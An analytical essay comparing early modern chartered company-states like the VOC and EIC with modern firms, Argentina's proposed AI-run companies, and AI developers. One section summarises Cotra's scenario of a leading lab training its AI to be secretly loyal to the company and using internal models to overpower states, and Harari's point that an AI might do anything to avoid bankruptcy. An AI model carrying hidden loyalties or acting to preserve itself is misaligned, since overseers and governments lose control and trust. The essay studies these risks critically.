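Otto von Bismarck wrote in 1868 that the expenditure on colonies "very often exceeds the gain". Chartered companies could make investors bear that expense. In the 1880s, as Germany's chancellor, he used them to administer new protectorates in Africa, New Guinea and the Marshall Islands. Britain chartered companies for East Africa and southern Africa, and Portugal chartered the Nyasaland Company. Some governments copied passages from the early modern charters word for word.

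Phillips and Sharman write that the results "ranged from the disappointing to the farcical". The German companies and the British East Africa Company folded within a few years, and governments absorbed their territories. The New Guinea Company, founded by a group of Berlin bankers, ran its colony only from 1885 to 1899. Colley retells the book's story of a former vice-admiral who took charge there and was "deeply offended" when German naval officers would not salute him because he was from a private company.

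Phillips and Sharman argue that governments wanted private money but would no longer share the powers of war, rule and diplomacy, so the new companies bore the costs of empire without the freedom that had helped the VOC and EIC profit from it. This explanation fits the German companies fairly well.

But Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company had a good deal of freedom. Its own forces conquered Matabeleland, in what is now Zimbabwe, in 1893, and it governed the surrounding colony until 1923, yet it paid its shareholders no dividend in all that time. So a lack of power can't be the whole explanation. The company had counted on far more gold than it found, and by the 1880s few places still open to European conquest offered anything like the spice trade or Bengal's taxes. Even a company with the VOC's full powers might have lost money in New Guinea.

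### Could company-states return?

Phillips and Sharman end their book with the private security industry. In Krause's summary, they ask whether it will come to resemble the powerful early company-states or the weak ones of the nineteenth century. According to the Asian Review of Books, they consider it a stretch to compare company-states with modern multinationals or state-owned firms. Colley quotes their judgement that companies no longer have "any independent influence" in the international system, since none could own "private aircraft carriers, attack submarines, armoured divisions, or fighter squadrons".

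The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, has come closest to an exception. It had some of the weapons on Phillips and Sharman's list but still could not stand up to a state. NDU Press (2019), the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes a battle in Syria in which 500 Wagner men with artillery and T-72 tanks attacked a gas plant held by about 30 American special forces. American warplanes then arrived in waves and defeated them. In 2023 Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, led his men in a march on Moscow against his own government, but he gave up within about a day.

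Western security firms have been less independent than Wagner, though they have sometimes faced very little accountability. Penatzer notes that private contractors outnumbered American military personnel during the Iraq War. In 2007 guards from one firm, Blackwater, killed seventeen civilians in Baghdad. The occupation authorities had exempted contractors from Iraqi law, and American military courts could not try them because they were civilians. An American court convicted four of the guards in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020. Blackwater's founder, Erik Prince, now argues that the United States should govern weak countries again through private firms. His own business is much more modest. His company Vectus Global has a $10 million-a-year contract to fight criminal networks around Peru's gold mines. Such a firm works for a government for a fee and has no territory, taxes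 or courts of its own.

Phillips and Sharman are therefore right about mercenaries, but heavy weapons are a poor test of whether a company has independent influence. The early EIC was no match for the Mughal army, yet their own history treats it as one of the main links between Europe and Asia, because it could trade, negotiate and make itself useful to rulers who could have crushed it. The EIC of 1700 would hardly meet the standard they apply to modern firms.

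Colley makes a different objection, that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, may be "a kind of modern company-state". Such a company would not need aircraft carriers if its technology could "control and subvert" other people's. She points to the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China paid for and Huawei helped to equip. In 2018 journalists reported that the building was bugged and that information had been passing to servers in China for five years. She also wonders whether Huawei's staff abroad ever think like the VOC official who said of his directors in the Netherlands that "we do things here as we best understand".

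Huawei is a weak example of this. Colley does not vouch for the bugging story, and even if it is true, spying on an office is much less serious than taking control of a warship. If the information went to the Chinese government, Huawei was acting as that government's agent, whereas a company-state pursued its own interests. The comparison with the VOC also leaves out distance, since Huawei's headquarters can phone its staff in Addis Ababa.

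Governments have also shown that they can shut Huawei out. The United States restricted its access to American technology in 2019, and in 2020 Britain ordered its phone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks. Woods argues in *Tech Firms Are Not Sovereigns* that states have brought hugely powerful companies under control, which suggests that state sovereignty is "alive and well". But Britain gave its phone companies until 2027 to comply, which shows that a government can have full legal authority over a supplier and still take years to stop depending on it.

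SpaceX is better evidence for Colley's argument. Reviewing *Outsourcing Empire* in the TLS (2021), the historian David Armitage suggested that Elon Musk's rocket company might be a closer descendant of the company-states than Blackwater, because company-states had helped empires to conquer distance cheaply. SpaceX has since affected the course of a war. Musk has said that in 2022 he refused an emergency request to switch on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, around Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet. He had this influence without any armed force because Ukraine needed his network and could not quickly replace it. His power is limited, though, because SpaceX needs launch licences from the American government and earns much of its money from it.

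## How the comparison is used for AI companies, and where it holds

Colley and Armitage compared Huawei and SpaceX with company-states while reviewing Phillips and Sharman's book. The writers who have compared AI companies with the East India Companies since 2025 mostly take their history from other sources. Yuval Noah Harari uses the term "company-state" but credits it only to "historians". William Dalrymple, who has written four books about the EIC, draws on his own work. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) relies on Srivastava for its account of the EIC. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) comes closest to Phillips and Sharman's subject but mentions no historical company. Phillips and Sharman are therefore not responsible for these arguments, especially as they think it a stretch to compare company-states with modern multinationals.

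### Milei, Harari and the burning of Jayakarta

In late May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 company law. The bill would allow "automated companies", which algorithms or AI systems could run without human employees, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026). On 4 June President Javier Milei promoted the plan in the Financial Times, calling the new firms "non-human corporations". He cited the VOC as a precedent, arguing that it had made Amsterdam a world centre of trade and finance by pioneering limited liability.

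Harari answered in the same newspaper four days later. In the long extracts in La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa*, he argues that the VOC's innovation had its sharpest consequences in Jayakarta, a port in what is now Indonesia. The company captured the town in 1619, burned it and built Batavia in its place, as the seat of an empire it ran for its shareholders. Harari worries about legal personhood, the ability to own property, sign contracts and sue in one's own name. He says a country that gave this to AI systems could become "not a company-state, but an AI-state", with non-human corporations governing its people.

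Milei (2026), in *Legal personhood for AI companies*, replied that the VOC had an army, territory and treaty powers because a government had delegated them. "It was the State that caused and allowed the abuse," he wrote. An AI company would have none of these powers, and the law could seize its assets or dissolve it.

Milei and Harari each pick out one part of the company-state. The VOC limited its shareholders' losses, but it also had a legal monopoly, capital that investors could not withdraw, and its own soldiers and warships. If Ogilvie is right that it grew rich by seizing ports and spice-growing land, limited liability mostly explains how it raised the money to do so. A country that copied only limited liability would have little reason to expect Amsterdam's wealth or to fear company rule like Batavia's. The VOC needed soldiers to take Jayakarta, and the Argentine plan is about legal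 personhood, not private armies.

Milei is right that the VOC's charter delegated its powers, but "caused" is too strong. The States General could not supervise a governor in Java from Europe, and the company fought because it expected to profit. The EIC fits his argument even less well. The Mughal emperor gave it the right to tax Bengal, and Srivastava found that its leaders came to treat such powers as their own. Milei also writes that a legally incorporated company "will never hold" a monopoly of power, but the VOC more or less held one in Batavia. He could reply that it needed a state's permission first. But then the safeguard depends on governments never again delegating such powers, which company law alone can't guarantee.

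Harari's history also goes straight from the VOC's conquest to Indonesia's independence in the late 1940s. It leaves out that the company had collapsed by 1800 and that the Dutch state ruled the colony for most of the time in between. This partly supports Milei's view that governments are more dangerous than companies.

They also disagree about punishment. Harari argues that prison deters human executives but not an AI, which would presumably do anything to avoid bankruptcy, since bankruptcy would be its death. Milei answers that an AI with so much at stake should be more careful than a human. That is plausible for a healthy company, but a company about to fail, which is the case Harari describes, has little left to lose by breaking the law.

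Milei's best argument, that legal personhood gives victims identifiable assets to claim against, supports personhood but not limited liability, which restricts how much victims can recover. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, warns that a firm could set up an AI entity to take risks the firm would not take itself, then let the entity fail. He also points out that the VOC could act only at the speed of its human officers, whereas an AI system can be copied thousands of times. His claim that every corporate decision can be traced to an identifiable human director is less convincing, because the VOC's directors often did not know what their men in Asia were doing.

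### What the bill requires of humans

The bill does not go as far as the companies Harari describes, which act without any human taking part or bearing responsibility. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) describes the bill's most autonomous format, modelled on a decentralised autonomous organisation, which records its transactions on a blockchain. Human shareholders would be optional, but the company would need a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. It would also need a human compliance officer where money-laundering rules apply. Legal commentators on the draft add that directors would still be responsible for the actions of any AI system they set up or oversee.

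These requirements weaken Harari's objection but do not remove it. The promoter's liability appears to cover only the company's founding obligations, whereas an AI company could do most of its damage years later. Supervision may also be ineffective if the director cannot understand the system's decisions.

The bill has moved slowly. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind it, defended it before a Senate committee in June, where it met objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, 2026). It then stalled until the committee took it up again on 11 August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). Later that month, the committee heard specialists with differing views (La Prensa, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*, 2026). Milei has since put eleven subjects on Congress's agenda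 for December. Those that de Urieta highlights in *El Gobierno activa el Congreso en diciembre* include the 2027 budget and political reform, but not the companies bill. As of early December 2026, neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill.

### Dalrymple on lobbying, war and the state

Dalrymple makes a broader comparison, with the big American technology companies. The New York Times published his essay in August 2026, and the Indian newspaper DT Next carried it as *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*. Common Dreams summarises it in *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint*.

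His first parallel is lobbying. In 1693 investigators found that the EIC had been using its shares to buy influence with ministers and members of Parliament. Later it backed candidates who favoured its policies. The biggest technology firms spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025 and employ about one lobbyist for every two members of Congress. Elon Musk spent $290 million on the 2024 elections.

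Dalrymple thinks the greater danger comes when a government legislates on a company's behalf. After rescuing the EIC with a loan in 1773, Parliament let it ship its unsold tea directly to America, undercutting colonial merchants. Dalrymple writes that Britain lost thirteen colonies as a result. This is an exaggeration, since colonists had been protesting against British taxes for years, but the law does show how a government with a stake in a company's survival can make policy in its favor.

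His second parallel is military, and his main example is Musk's refusal to enable Starlink near Crimea. He adds that in June 2025 the US Army made executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit. He concedes that technology companies have no standing armies and have conquered no territory. In 2019, in a passage quoted by History News Network, he called modern corporations "tame beasts" compared with the EIC. He now considers his reassurances of that year naive.

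Some of his numbers make the resemblance look closer than it is. He compares Nvidia's market value of over $5 trillion with Germany's gross domestic product, but market value is the price of all a company's shares, while GDP is what a country produces in a year. He also writes that about 40 percent of members of the House of Commons held EIC stock in the early 1770s, far more than Penatzer's figure of nearly a quarter. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, credits the EIC with half of global trade in the early nineteenth century, which is surely much too high. The essay acknowledges that today's technology companies may lack the EIC's economic and military power, but describes their cultural and political influence as arguably greater.

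Dalrymple concludes that "states can master corporations". British governments took 85 years to do it, from the act of 1773 to the Crown's takeover of India in 1858. But the EIC was asking the government for a loan at the start of that period and had lost its trade well before the end, so its defeat is weak evidence that a government can control a company that doesn't need its money. Mastering the company also did little for the people it had ruled, because, as Dalrymple acknowledges, Britain went on exploiting India much as before.

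Dalrymple's recent American example is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Pentagon ordered it to allow the use of its models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused because it would not permit their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Defense Department labelled it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued, and the case was still open when Dalrymple wrote. He takes this as proof that the American state is still more powerful than AI companies. The dispute does show that the government can punish an AI company, but the government could drop Anthropic partly because it had similar contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

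The political scientist Allison Stanger made a more sweeping comparison in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2025. She likened the EIC's gradual takeover of India to how DOGE, the cost-cutting office Musk led, spread rapidly through the American government. In the passage The Jackpot reposted as *The AI Raj*, she writes that AI companies use data pipelines, data centres and algorithms where the EIC used trading posts and private armies. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard quotes her prediction that algorithms will capture information systems, companies will turn critical infrastructure into a weapon, and cryptocurrency will escape public accountability.

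DOGE is a poor match for the EIC. Musk's authority there came from the president, not from any company, and he soon left. The EIC had its own revenue and army in India and governed there for about a century.

### Cotra's argument that a company could overpower states

Cotra, an AI researcher, writes about a possible future rather than what companies can do now. She first argues that as AI gets better at finding software flaws, committing fraud, spreading propaganda and guiding drones, people will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against it. Eventually every country's military would depend on AI completely.

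Cotra writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. That gap is small while progress is steady. But if AI begins to speed up AI research enormously, a company a few months ahead could develop systems vastly more powerful than its competitors'. Other companies' AI would then be useless as a defence, and the police and the military would have to rely on the leading company's AI.

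The company could abuse this position by training its AI to be secretly loyal to the company or its chief executive, even when a government is using it. It could also keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

The argument holds only if progress is fast enough to make a few months' lead decisive and the government does not step in first. Cotra acknowledges that a great deal depends on the first condition, but she says less about the second. A reader called Linch replied under her essay that governments would more probably nationalise AI companies, in part or in full, which would concentrate power in a different way. The history of company-states gives this reply some support, since governments took over the territories of both Dutch companies and the EIC. But they did so after the companies had got into trouble, whereas the AI company in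 Cotra's argument would be at its strongest when the government needed to act.

Keeping several companies evenly matched would prevent one from dominating, but Cotra thinks a tighter race would leave less time to make AI safe. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. A third party would check that they complied. The sales requirement would work a little like the act of 1813, which opened Indian trade to other merchants while the EIC still governed India, because it would end a company's exclusive access to something valuable without taking over the company.

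### Companies and states that strengthen each other

Dalrymple and Cotra mostly describe a contest that either the company or the state must win. Singh and Reuel think this is too simple, because each can strengthen the other as well as weaken it. They give one case of each:

| | Company and state | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Company weakens state | Meta and the United States | Russian operatives used Facebook to interfere in the 2016 election |
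| State weakens company | The EU and AI developers | The EU imposed rules on safety and transparency |
| Company strengthens state | DeepSeek and China | The company censors its AI models and supports state surveillance |
| State strengthens company | The Trump administration and American developers | The government removed regulation and backed Stargate, a data-centre project |

This describes the early company-states better than rivalry does. The States General gave the VOC a monopoly, and the VOC fought the republic's enemies at investors' expense. Stargate partly resembles this arrangement. President Trump presented it as a national project, while OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX lead plans to spend up to $500 billion by 2029.

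The framework sorts cases but does not measure how much power anyone gained or lost. As Singh and Reuel say, it also leaves out longer-term effects. A company that helps with surveillance strengthens the government at first, but the government may come to depend on the company's technology. Similarly, the EIC was at first a useful source of customs revenue for Britain, but Parliament later felt it had to rescue the company.

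Their European case also shows how far governments' laws reach. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets safety and transparency rules for others, and it applies to foreign companies that operate in the EU. No European government could have expected the VOC to obey such rules promptly in Java. But laws still take time, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

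### The comparison, feature by feature

None of these writers compares company-states and AI companies feature by feature, so the judgements in the last column below are inferences from the evidence so far, not findings by Phillips and Sharman or anyone else.

| Feature | Company-states | AI companies in 2026 | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State dependence on private capital and skill | Rulers could not afford fleets and garrisons in Asia | Companies develop nearly all the leading models | Yes for skill, less so for capital |
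| Formal grant of powers | Charters allowed war, treaties, courts and taxes | Companies have ordinary legal rights and government contracts | No |
| Armed force | Companies had their own soldiers and warships | Companies supply armed forces but have none | Mostly no |
| Monopoly | Charters banned competitors | Several companies compete closely | No, unless one pulls far ahead |
| Distance from the home government | Letters took many months | Governments can reach companies at once but know little about unreleased models | Partly |
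| State's ability to take the function back | Governments took over, often after decades | Governments can ban or stop buying a product more easily than replace it | Partly |

Dependence on private skill is the closest match. *Silicon Sovereigns* notes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford's AI Index counted in 2022. Dependence on private capital is a weaker match, because for the American government it is largely a choice. The government spends about $7 trillion a year and could fund something on the scale of Stargate itself.

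Distance gave the VOC and EIC their freedom. AI companies, by contrast, are headquartered within easy reach of their governments and are caught up in the rivalry between the United States and China. In this respect they are more like the Atlantic companies, which European governments easily drew into their wars. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is roughly what Phillips and Sharman's theory would predict. Secrecy could give an AI company the VOC's kind of freedom. If it used a powerful model only internally, as Cotra fears, officials might learn what the model could do months too late.

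Taking the function back could also be harder than it was in 1858, when the Crown took over the EIC's army and the work of governing India. A government that nationalised an AI company could seize its computers and models, but the company's researchers could resign, and many would have job offers from competitors or other countries.
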